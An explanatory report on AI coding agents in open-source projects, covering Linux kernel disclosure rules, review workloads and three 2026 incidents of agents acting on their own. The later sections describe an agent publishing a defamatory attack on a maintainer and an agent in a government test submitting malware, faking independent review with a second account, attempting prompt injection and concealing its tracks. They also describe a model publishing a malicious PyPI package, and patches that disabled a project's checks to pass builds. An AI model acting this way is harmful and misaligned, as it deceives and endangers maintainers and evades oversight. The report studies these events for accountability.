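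Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the commits that might be affected if a copyright ruling went against one LLM, or if an LLM proved prone to a particular kind of security flaw. He wouldn't guess whether the name would ever be useful in either case. Theodore Ts'o pointed out that naming the model isn't always practical, because some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public.

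Jeff Layton went further than Brauner and proposed removing the requirement. He wrote that many people tried to follow it in good faith but not everyone did, and that it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, asked him not to. Kroah-Hartman wanted to know when someone was using an LLM so that he could review the patch accordingly, and he said that the label was already useful for many patches in his areas of the kernel. He didn't care which model it named and would have accepted a made-up name. If he suspected that a contributor had left the label out, he could ask, and if they lied, "that's on them".

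Vlastimil Babka thought that labelling LLM-assisted patches would penalise only the contributors who disclose, so they would stop disclosing. Others can deny using an LLM, and even many obvious signs in a patch are not definite proof. He believed this had probably happened already with patches to the kernel's memory-management code. He wanted maintainers to use their own judgement instead and give low priority to whatever looks like slop to them.

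Pinchart answered that contributors who hide their use of AI lose the trust of maintainers. Losing that trust would hurt a regular contributor who was found out, but it matters little to somebody who wants a single patch accepted or who can come back under another name.

Even honest disclosures did not always reach the permanent record. When circulating Brauner's proposal, Corbet noted that at least one maintainer removed the labels from patches before applying them.

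### What the October decision changed

On 8 October 2026, about thirty kernel developers met in Prague for the Maintainers Summit, an annual invitation-only meeting. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which draws on LWN's account, reports that they agreed to drop the required label. Corbet told them to enforce the rule or abandon it. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed of using LLMs, and he worried that a mandatory label might scare them away from the tools.

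Shuah Khan still found the label useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" label instead, which Arnd Bergmann said would help him decide whom to spend time helping. The idea makes some sense, because once most patches involve AI, labeling the ones that don't is more informative. But contributors who wanted Bergmann's help would then have a reason to use the label falsely.

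Levin, whose own patch had gone into 6.15 without a label, posted the change to the documentation the next day. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal.

The maintainers' decision to stop requiring people to declare LLM use applies to all contributors. Levin's patch deletes the requirement from the instructions that they all follow, and by November the Linux kernel documentation on AI assistants no longer had a section on labels. Some headlines gave the impression that the decision freed only maintainers, such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), although the text beneath that headline states that maintainers "have ruled that people no longer have to declare their LLM usage".

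Slashdot's text also goes too far because the kernel's developers still want disclosure. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes LWN's report that maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created". The developers at the summit agreed that this information need not be in the commit message and suggested putting it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Pinchart had also pointed out in July that the kernel's separate guidelines on generated content ask contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools. Linuxiac reports that Levin's patch does not change those guidelines. A contributor whose agent wrote a patch should therefore still tell the maintainers, but no longer has to do so in a fixed form.

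In October, Pinchart continued to argue that the project needed clear expectations about AI use, even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds replied that there would be no "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'" and sarcastically proposed a ban on compilers, though Pinchart does not seem to have been asking for a ban. Torvalds's own conduct that week was a better argument for his side. He posted a series of ten patches and told reviewers much more about how they were made than an "Assisted-by" line would have. According to Slashdot, he explained that Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself.

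The July discussion had already covered this trade-off. One developer favoured the cover letter because it lets the author describe how they used the tool. Another preferred a standard label as clearer and easier. Either is adequate for a reviewer, but a label in the commit message is more useful to somebody investigating years later, because Git stores that message and not the cover letter. With only cover letters, an investigator looking for every commit from one model would have to match commits to old emails and interpret each author's description. Torvalds complained about similar work during the SCO dispute.

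The post on LPAR objects to the decision, arguing that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether LLM-generated code introduced them. That is a real loss in principle, but most AI-assisted patches lacked the label, so it couldn't have settled the question either. The post also argues that without a record of which parts are AI-generated, nobody will be able to claim US copyright in Linux or enforce its licence. This is much less convincing, because the Copyright Office guidance it quotes is about how applicants should describe their work, and "Assisted-by" never marked which lines an AI had written.

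### How much AI use goes undisclosed

Corbet counted 706 labelled commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. For Linux 7.3, LWN counted 1,884 labelled commits out of 18,533 up to the seventh test version, or about 10%. The increase could reflect more use of AI, more honesty about it, or both.

These figures give the share of all commits that have a label. The disclosure rate is the share of AI-assisted commits that have one, and it can't be calculated because nobody knows how many commits were AI-assisted. At the summit, Dave Airlie, who maintains graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs, but that counts a developer who uses an LLM for one patch in twenty the same as one who uses it for everything. If AI helped with half of the commits in 7.3, contributors labelled about a fifth of those. If it helped with a fifth, they labelled about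 half. LWN considers the true share of AI-assisted work to be much higher than 10%, which makes the second case look optimistic.

Linux Stans reports that labels are missing because some contributors never read the rule and others knew it but chose not to disclose, partly for fear of a backlash. A reminder in the submission tools might reach contributors who don't know the rule. Stricter enforcement could make those who knowingly leave out the label more secretive, especially if maintainers give labeled patches the lowest priority.

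The label would probably have lost value even if every contributor had complied. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that Torvalds credited AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel. Maintainers can give labeled patches extra attention if they make up one patch in ten, but not if they make up nine in ten. A bare "Assisted-by: LLM" is then little help, and a useful label would have to include which model the author used and for what. Brauner and Layton objected to collecting that detail.

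### Can reviewers recognise undisclosed AI use?

Experienced maintainers sometimes feel sure they can tell. In one public exchange, a kernel developer judged a contributor to be "clearly an AI Agent" because it answered reviewers with phrases such as "I now understand your concerns". Another participant thought it was either an agent or a person making heavy use of one. Writing style is poor evidence for distinguishing the two, but the difference matters a great deal for accountability. A person using an agent is reading the replies and could be asked to take responsibility, whereas if the contributor is just an agent, perhaps nobody is reading them.

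There seem to be no good measurements of how often people correctly judge whether an agent wrote a patch, at least for established projects. A test would need patches whose origin the researchers knew, and contributors who conceal their use of AI don't provide that information. Short patches are probably the hardest to judge. Ana's three-line fix would look much the same from any competent author, and she could rewrite an agent's commit message in a minute.

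Mistakes would also do harm. If a detector wrongly flagged one human-written patch in twenty, and half of the commits in 7.3 involved no AI, it would have flagged about 460 commits in error. A maintainer who treated those flags as proof would be accusing honest people, many of them volunteers, of lying. Kroah-Hartman's method of asking the contributor is gentler and probably more useful, since the answer also shows whether they understand the patch. But it can't catch someone who understands the patch and lies about the tool.

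### An agent that built a record

Babka worried about people who hide their tools, but an agent's account can also pass for a person's. In February 2026 Socket, a company that looks for attacks on open-source packages, described a GitHub account named "Kai Gritun". In about two weeks the account opened roughly a hundred pull requests across nearly as many projects, and maintainers merged some of them. Its GitHub profile did not say that it was an agent. That came to light when the agent emailed a maintainer who worked at Socket, described itself as autonomous and offered its help, citing the merged patches as credentials.

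Socket did not report any malicious code, and the projects may well have welcomed the fixes. But a list of merged patches used to be fairly good evidence that a person had spent months learning how several projects work. Jia Tan took fourteen months to get from a first patch to merge rights on xz. A handful of accepted patches falls far short of merge rights, and a single account isn't enough to tell how often agents do this. Still, an operator could run many such accounts at once with very little effort, and a maintainer who looked only at their contribution histories would see busy, helpful newcomers.

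Maintainers would have learned from a truthful label on every commit that "Kai Gritun" was an agent, but not who was running it.

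## Does maintainer review still work as a check?

A maintainer can review a patch without knowing who or what wrote it. The case for judging only the code depends on that review, because if it reliably catches bad patches, it matters less whether "Kai Gritun" is a person. But careful review takes time, and maintainers had enough time partly because people wrote patches slowly.

### What reviewers look for

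Reviewers look for defects and also ask whether a change suits the project's design and conventions, whether its tests are adequate, and whether anyone will be able to maintain it in five years. Review also spreads knowledge, because at least one person besides the author reads the code.

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose Ana's coding agent fixes a crash on empty files by making the library return an empty result for any file it can't read. The tests pass, but damaged files now look empty too. A reviewer who knows the library might notice this in a minute, while someone new to it might need an hour.

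Reviewing a patch has always been slow, but writing one usually took longer, and Robles and German's point about effort as a filter depends on that difference. A maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, quoted in *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), said that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code".

### How a review queue grows

Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week for review and needs half an hour per patch, so she can review ten. Her contributors spend a combined 40 hours a week writing patches and need five hours per patch, so they produce eight. She can review them all with an hour to spare.

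Now the contributors use agents, and each patch takes them 15 minutes. They can cut their combined effort from 40 hours to five and still send 20 patches a week. The maintainer reads ten and the other ten wait. After 12 weeks the queue holds 120 patches, which would take her another 12 weeks to read even if nobody sent any more.

The project may also end up with fewer good patches. Suppose six of the original eight patches were worth merging, and eight of the new 20 are. Contributors now submit more good patches, but the maintainer reads only half of all submissions and finds about four good ones a week instead of six.

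The maintainer could read each patch in 15 minutes and check it less thoroughly. She could close some without reading them, or limit how many each person may have open, which GitHub now allows. Or she could get help with the reading, possibly from another AI.

A single patch can cause the same problem. A member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript outside a web browser, submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with Claude Code. At 400 lines an hour, again an invented figure, one reviewer would need more than a working week to read it. Yang and colleagues report that the pull request provoked a petition by over 80 developers for a project-wide ban on AI-assisted contributions. The project knew who had submitted the code and could question them, so having a known author who can answer questions is not enough to make a patch reviewable.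 The petitioners asked for a ban rather than a size limit, which suggests that length wasn't their only objection.

### How large is the flood?

For most projects, the measured increase is much smaller than in the example. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares activity in 294 widely used projects in 2025 with a forecast based on data from 2023 and 2024. Contributors submitted 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, which is about 520 extra a week across all the projects, or fewer than two per project. The share that maintainers merged was only about 1% below the forecast, but it was 18% below for people who contributed to a project just once.

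An average like this hides projects such as Kibana, a data-analysis tool, where weekly pull requests rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025. The method has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in 2025. Afroz and colleagues also removed accounts marked as bots, which would exclude agents that submit under their own names, such as Devin.

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose title or label showed that a maintainer considered them AI slop. They found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026, from 1,074 authors in only 76 projects. Two projects account for about 42% of them: Transformers, a library for running AI models, and Click, a toolkit for command-line programs. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May,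 then stayed about level for two months. These counts are a minimum because many maintainers close bad patches without labelling them.

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 patches they called slop. That number is low almost by definition, because a maintainer who calls a patch slop has already decided against it, so it doesn't show that review works. Raskin and colleagues could not count the bad patches that nobody recognised.

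Their data are more informative about how maintainers decide. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six hours. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of them, mostly in the two largest cases, and for another 117 the only reason they gave was that the patch looked AI-generated. They also rejected 76 patches because they duplicated an open one, 64 because they did not fix the problem, and 42 because they failed to build. A few patches had changed or removed the project's automated checks so that the build would pass.

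Size would not have helped maintainers sort these patches. The typical patch was a single commit that changed two files, the same as the typical pull request in a study from before AI coding tools. Only 14% of contributors disclosed AI use at the start. About 4% protested when a maintainer flagged or closed their work. The maintainers may usually have judged correctly, but people who send a patch and move on also have little reason to argue, and a newcomer wrongly accused of using AI may leave.

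### The agent patches that get merged

Most agent-authored patches never receive such a label. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had produced in 116,211 GitHub repositories by 1 August 2025. The merge rates below come from smaller samples of popular projects. The first column is based on *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), and the second on *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026). Both give the merged share of closed pull requests.

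| Agent | To June 2025 | To November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 75% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 62% | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 54% | 69% |
| Cursor | 71% | 54% |
| Devin | 50% | 38% |

The merge rate for human pull requests in the first sample was 83%. Three agents have a higher rate in the second sample than in the first, and two have a lower one. These differences don't establish a trend, because the second sample covers only Python projects and includes less popular ones, and the first has fewer than 150 pull requests each for Cursor and Claude Code. Across all five agents, the merge rate in the second sample was 77%.

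A merge is also weak evidence that anyone reviewed the code. In the 2025 analysis, Li and colleagues found no recorded review for 58% of agent pull requests and 75% of human ones. Maintainers can read a patch and merge it without filing a review, so some of these were still read. But half of the accepted Codex pull requests were merged within 18 minutes, compared with almost four hours for human ones.

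One likely explanation for the high merge rate is that many of these patches came from inside the project. Codex opens pull requests from the account of the developer who launched it, and a maintainer can merge their own agent's work within minutes. If so, the rate mainly shows that developers like what their own tools produce, and it is weak evidence of how often maintainers would merge work from a stranger's agent.

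Bugs found after merging are better evidence. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of merged human ones and checked how often each had introduced a bug. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to have introduced one, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. However, the agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the comparison can't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

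### Evidence that AI is helping

The case for AI-assisted patches is strongest in Linux. In 2026 Torvalds repeatedly remarked on the size of the kernel's release candidates, the weekly test versions that precede a release. LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026) quotes him as seeing, as with version 7.0, more patches than usual, "probably due to AI tooling". In May he complained about AI-generated bug reports, which according to GamingOnLinux (2026) had made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same bugs.

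By August he was calling the large number of fixes "the new normal". Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* quotes him attributing many of them to review by AI tools. He wasn't thrilled about the volume, but wrote that nothing looked particularly scary and most of the changes were fairly small.

Torvalds was more hopeful on 8 November, when he announced the second release candidate of Linux 7.4. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026), AI fixes had become so routine that he expected to stop mentioning them. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, had told him that developers there were now fixing bugs faster than people reported new ones. Torvalds thought that most other areas had not reached that point, but that this might be starting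 to change.

Torvalds was talking about the backlog of bugs, though this is sometimes taken to mean that the flood of patches has peaked. Patches were still coming, and the first release candidate of the same version was the largest ever. AI was not the only cause of its size. Linuxiac attributes much of the apparent size to Coccinelle, an older, rule-based program that makes the same edit in many files. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, adds that developers may have hurried to get their work in because they expected this version to receive long-term support. In September Torvalds had blamed AI for another large release candidate, but Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, reports that he was mostly joking.

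If BPF's experience spreads, the number of fixes to review should eventually fall, because old code contains a limited number of bugs. Each good fix also prevents later reports that somebody would have had to read. New features have no such limit, since people can keep proposing them. The kernel also has many experienced maintainers to share the reading, unlike a hobby project such as xz.

The programmer Miguel de Icaza has seen a similar improvement on a much smaller project. He maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs, and estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests he receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he recalls looking through other people's modified copies of his code and finding AI-written fixes that hid symptoms without solving the underlying problem. Someone had apparently set an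 agent to work on all his open issues at once, and none of the results was worth merging.

He writes that over the past year AI fixes have gone from wrong to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". People who would once have reported a bug and waited for him to find a free evening now send a patch with the report. Even a flawed patch shows him that a real user had a real problem, and it gives him somewhere to start.

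This is one maintainer's impression, and he doesn't count how many patches he accepts, but it doesn't contradict the figures on slop. De Icaza hears mainly from people who use his library and want it to work. Raskin and colleagues suggest that some people who submitted flagged patches wanted to improve their GitHub profiles or were curious about what their agents could do. Whether a patch is useful or a nuisance could depend on the contributor's motive, even when the model is the same.

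### What a reviewer learns from asking

Suppose a reviewer asks Ana why she put the length check in the decoder rather than in the code that calls it. Her answer may lead to a better patch. It also shows the reviewer whether she understands the library, and therefore how closely to read the rest of her patch and how much to trust her next one.

An agent can often help with the patch. In an example from Li and colleagues, a reviewer commented on a pull request by GitHub Copilot, and the agent made the correction in a new commit and replied. For a small mistake, this may be quicker than waiting for a volunteer to fix it after work.

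But the agent's answer doesn't show what Ana understands. De Icaza describes contributors who paste his review comments into a chatbot and paste back whatever it produces. He calls them "Promptsplainers" and says even an occasional one can fill a maintainer with rage. The maintainer is in effect questioning a chatbot through the contributor, which is slower than asking one himself.

Reviewers also lose a way of teaching. One mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues could once see from a patch what had confused the contributor and which design decisions had been hard, but "now these gaps are smeared by LLM". Another had enjoyed reviewing beginners' mistakes because they came from a genuine effort to learn, and now felt that mentors were doing "free work for robots". Explaining a mistake used to teach someone who might later help run the project, but that effort is wasted if the contributor passes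 the explanation to a chatbot without reading it.

An honest contributor's explanation of a patch used to be useful evidence that they understood it, because people who didn't understand a patch usually found it hard to explain. A fluent explanation never proved good faith, as shown by the commit messages of Jia Tan, who planted the xz Utils backdoor. With an agent's help, a contributor can now send the same confident explanation whether or not they understand the patch. A reviewer might learn more by asking them about it on a call, but few maintainers have time to do that with every newcomer.

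De Icaza is less pessimistic than some of his colleagues. He points out that maintainers are still dealing with a person, whom they can teach to use the tools better. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, and 67% said they would be likely to make contributors show that they understood a submission before accepting it.

### AI reviewers

Agents might reduce the work of reviewing patches as well as writing them. De Icaza runs review tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI before he reads a contributor's patch line by line. He says they routinely find design flaws, rare side effects and changes that would break other programs, some of which would take him hours to trace. He then tells the contributor what to fix. If the contributor has disappeared and the bug is critical, he can finish the patch himself. He pays for the tools and also runs them on his own changes.

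Kernel developers also use AI in review, and Torvalds's remarks show that the tools are finding problems in code that human reviewers had accepted. Slashdot's report mentions one memory bug that had been in the kernel for eight years. Human review was imperfect long before agents started sending patches, so AI reviewers should be compared with what people actually catch.

Other developers are divided on whether to use AI reviewers as a first filter. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 48% said they would be likely to and 39% said they would be unlikely to. Reliable figures on how many serious bugs these tools miss and how many false alarms they raise would help settle this. A tool that raises ten false alarms for each real bug may take more of a maintainer's time than it saves.

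The writer and the reviewer may also share blind spots. Li and colleagues found that GitHub's own review bot accounted for 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. If a model misunderstands a file format when writing code, a closely related model may misunderstand it in the same way when reviewing that code. Li and colleagues raise this concern but did not measure how often it happens. Using reviewers from two companies, as de Icaza does, probably reduces the risk, although models trained on much the same public code may still make some of the same mistakes.

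Some projects now use agents both to write code and to review it. A maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, which writes a fix and opens a pull request. A review bot comments, Copilot revises the code, and a person decides whether to merge it. In the 2025 sample, 37% of Copilot's pull requests had reviews from both people and bots, a much more thorough review than most patches written by people received.

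This arrangement avoids several of the problems with unsolicited patches. The maintainers choose the task, so they don't have to read fixes that nobody wanted, and they know who started the agent. But a person still has to understand the result. If a bot generates the kernel's Reviewed-by statement, no one has put their reputation behind it.

### Can the person who prompted the agent approve its patch?

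Many projects require someone other than the author to approve a change, and GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. When an agent writes the code, the effect of this rule depends on which account opens the pull request. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them, so GitHub treats that developer as the author and blocks their approval. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so GitHub treats the developer as a separate reviewer, who could approve a patch that no one else has seen.

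When GitHub introduced its Copilot coding agent in 2025, it barred developers from approving pull requests they had asked the agent to write. A project that uses another company's bot may need to make the same rule itself. The Linux kernel's rule that only humans can sign off on code has a similar effect, because the submitter's own reading of the code doesn't replace the maintainer's review.

GitHub's rule seems right for changes that matter, though there is a reasonable argument for counting the prompter as a reviewer. Ana didn't write the agent's code, so she may notice a missing check as readily as anyone else. But she is badly placed to notice that she asked for the wrong thing. If she told the agent to stop the crash and it did so by treating damaged files as empty, the patch does what she asked. She also wants the fix merged, and after an hour of working with the agent she may have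 accepted its explanation of the bug.

The rule is hard to apply in a project with one maintainer, who has no colleague to ask. Lasse Collin was in that position for years at xz, until he was joined by Jia Tan, who later planted a backdoor in the code. An agent might even improve review for a lone maintainer who used to merge her own fixes without anyone else reading them, as long as she reads the agent's code before merging it.

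## What happened when agents acted on their own?

A developer who launches an agent on their own project knows about its patches and can stop it. In three incidents in 2026, agents did things to strangers that no person seems to have approved in advance. A private individual was running the first agent as an experiment, and professional testers were running the other two with some of the usual safeguards switched off. No one seems to have deliberately aimed any of the three agents at a project, though attackers have done so in other cases.

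### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, which people download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an account named "MJ Rathbun" submitted a pull request to the project with a small speed improvement. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computers. A text file describes the agent's personality, and the agent can edit that file.

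In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes closing the pull request as routine, because matplotlib's policy requires a human who understands the change. He adds in a second post that the task was meant for beginners. He had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken him, so that a newcomer could learn from it.

The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It had searched his past contributions and the internet for material, and it presented invented details as fact. It accused him of prejudice and of rejecting the code because he felt threatened. In a pull request comment quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the agent linked to the post and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder".

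Some developers seriously hold that view, but this patch would have been rejected under it too. In further discussion, matplotlib's maintainers decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running it. Shambaugh had already closed the pull request for other reasons, so the agent was right that he had not rejected the code on its merits.

Published accounts disagree about the date of the pull request. Manita and Amari date it to 9 February, but Shambaugh places it within a 59-hour stretch of unbroken activity by the account. He charted the account's activity on GitHub, and his third post says the stretch ran from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. That must mean 10 to 13 February, since Willison linked to Shambaugh's first post on Thursday the 12th. The attack appeared eight hours into the stretch, probably early on Wednesday.

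Shambaugh learned of the attack from the agent's link. He had already recognised the account as an agent and knew roughly how OpenClaw worked, so he spent hours that day drafting a public reply. About a quarter of the comments he saw online still took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog and had not read his version. The agent published an apology a day after the attack, but the original attack stayed online. In *WTF*, Mossdorf quotes the agent as admitting "I crossed a line" and promising to read project guidelines more carefully.

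The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. He sees what followed as accountability working, because the site admitted the error, the reporter apologised and took responsibility, and readers knew whom to be angry with. In the case of MJ Rathbun, the program apologised to him, but he did not know who was running it.

### The same agent at SymPy

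*Morning Later* (Rathbun, 2026), a log the agent published on the Thursday afternoon, lists its open pull requests in seven other projects, including SymPy. Maintainers were already warning one another about the agent. On PySCF, a chemistry library, one commented that the account was an OpenClaw agent and suggested blocking it.

SymPy's maintainers had asked for details to add to the project's list of contributors. In the log, the agent asks "you", apparently its operator, which name and email address to give. It also leaves "you" to decide what to do about the warning at PySCF, and raises the idea of closing the pull request and reopening it from a different account. There is no sign that it did so, but a project that blocks one account can't assume that it has stopped the agent.

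SymPy had adopted an AI policy only weeks earlier, after a contributor complained in October 2025 about poor AI-generated pull requests. According to Manita and Amari, people at SymPy recognised the account within a day and rejected its patch, even though the policy did not cover agents working alone. The remark quoted earlier, that nobody would be accountable for an agent's patch, is better read as one contributor's opinion than as a finding by the project. Manita and Amari present it as the SymPy community's diagnosis, but they cite Manita's own proposal to amend the policy, which SymPy's maintainers closed without merging in March. A related issue was still open in May.

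The opinion still seems correct, and the gap is easy to fill in a written policy. SciPy's *AI Policy*, based largely on SymPy's, prohibits agents from submitting pull requests autonomously and requires a person to check the code first.

### What the operator said

Shambaugh had asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice nobody could find out whose computer this one was running on. About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduced their account in a fourth post.

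The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

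The operator had also told the agent to write a blog, so that they could read about its work without getting messages from it. The agent published its attack on this blog, which the operator was supposed to use to check on the agent. A public blog lets an operator find out what an agent has done, but only once everyone else can read it too.

The personality file was fairly tame. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh points out that it showed no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training. The operator didn't know when the line about not standing down was added. Because the agent could edit the file, either the agent or the operator might have written that line.

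Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. As evidence of autonomy, he cites activity at all hours, long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched them, and a difference in writing style between the agent and the operator. Willison found it plausible that an OpenClaw agent would do this unprompted, but noted that a person could easily have told it to.

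The activity record is good evidence that an agent was at work, but it doesn't rule out that the operator gave it even one instruction during those 59 hours. Private logs might have settled the question, but Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, leaving the agent's internals unrecoverable.

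The agent's exact degree of autonomy matters less for judging the operator than for research on AI behaviour. Even on the account most favourable to the operator, they sent an agent to deal with strangers, told it not to ask before replying and, for reasons they never explained, kept it running for six days after it attacked one of those strangers.

The operator faced few consequences. On the pull request, Shambaugh told the agent that such an attack would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how the situation developed. He later asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent stopped. He also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. He had found some clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt.

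### A government test that reached a real project

In the second case, the operator was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally stop a model from helping with an attack, to measure the most the models could do.

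In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. These figures are a poor guide to how often a fresh agent would misbehave, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

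That agent, running Mythos 5, searched the internet for material related to its task and found an open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It opened a pull request that looked like a fix for a crash, much like Ana's, but contained malicious code. It then pressed for approval by writing to both of the project's maintainers under invented names. It also tried prompt injection, which means planting text for another AI system to read and take as an instruction.

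A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment, and warned on the pull request that it was malware. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, shows that the agent denied the charge, used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and then used the first account to thank the second for the "independent verification". According to the report's summary of the model's reasoning, the agent had planned for the endorsement to look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

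The attempt failed because a maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment where a member of the public had opened the code, but AISI found no real-world harm.

Outsiders had recognised the attack and issued the public warning before AISI stopped the agent. On the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff traced it to the pull request and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test.

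Before publishing its report in early August, AISI told GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI and GitHub together removed what the agent had left behind and notified the GitHub users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted the other affected parties. Until they were notified, the maintainers could see only a few unfamiliar accounts and presumably had no reason to connect them with the British government.

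The false endorsements resemble the messages that pressed Lasse Collin to hand over control of xz. But AISI's timeline for this agent covers less than 35 hours, and the agent's account had none of the reputation that "Jia Tan" had built. Reviewers are wary of a stranger in a hurry. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent with a record like that of "Kai Gritun" would have been harder for reviewers to catch.

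AISI also explains how its own choices made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training. These choices don't fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't say when the agent understood that its targets were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. The open network surprised Willison more than the attacks did, which he thought entirely predictable under those conditions.

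### The malicious package on PyPI

Anthropic was the operator in the third case. Before releasing a model, it runs security exercises in which the model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. An outside partner had built this exercise. Mythos 5 was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

The model published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which people install most Python software. A new package there doesn't need a maintainer's approval, so nobody could refuse it the way the maintainer did in AISI's case. Fifteen systems installed it. One leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database. Anthropic's assessment (2026) covers this incident and three others, in which different Claude models also broke into real systems during exercises from the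 same partner.

Anthropic found the PyPI incident by searching about 141,000 transcripts of earlier tests, and disclosed it on 30 July along with two of the others. That search had missed a batch of transcripts. In August the company found the fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It says it has notified everyone affected. The company could reconstruct events in great detail because it had kept full records, but it reconstructed at least one of the incidents about seven months after it happened.

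In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the company took this largely at face value. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on its written reasoning.

Its researchers tested the model's explanation by restarting it from points in the original transcript and changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the task history, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

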